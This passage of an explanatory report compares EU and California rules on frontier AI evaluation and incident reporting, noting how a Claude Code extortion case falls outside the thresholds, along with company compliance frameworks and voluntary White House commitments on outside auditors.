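| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks | They must report it to the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | No, but following it is one way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards | They send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
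| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers must publish a report on the model, and large ones must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | They must tell the state within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. When the US government interrupted access to Mythos 5, it used export controls rather than an AI safety law.

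The duties to report incidents also leave out most of the misuse that providers have made public. California's SB 53 covers events such as deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations demanded up to about $500,000 from each. Anthropic published the case voluntarily and probably wouldn't have had to report it in California, because even if all 17 had paid that much, the total would have been about $8.5 million. The EU's definition might cover the case if the attack had seriously disrupted a hospital.

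Companies have written separate documents to comply with these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties in California and the EU. Under the EU rules, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes practices the law does not require. Anthropic also has a voluntary safety policy and a separate compliance document.

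TensorFeed, a website about AI, welcomes this split because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy the night before a launch but can't quietly abandon practices that the law requires. This is partly right, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and they can be fined if they don't. They can still weaken a framework, but they must publish and explain any important change within 30 days.

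Anthropic's release pause and the use of outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. Both companies have asked for more binding rules, but so far these are only proposals. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching safeguards. OpenAI wants Congress to set mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do, and until then it supports four further bills in California.

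The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary. Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised the White House they would meet both deadlines, but the law doesn't require them to.
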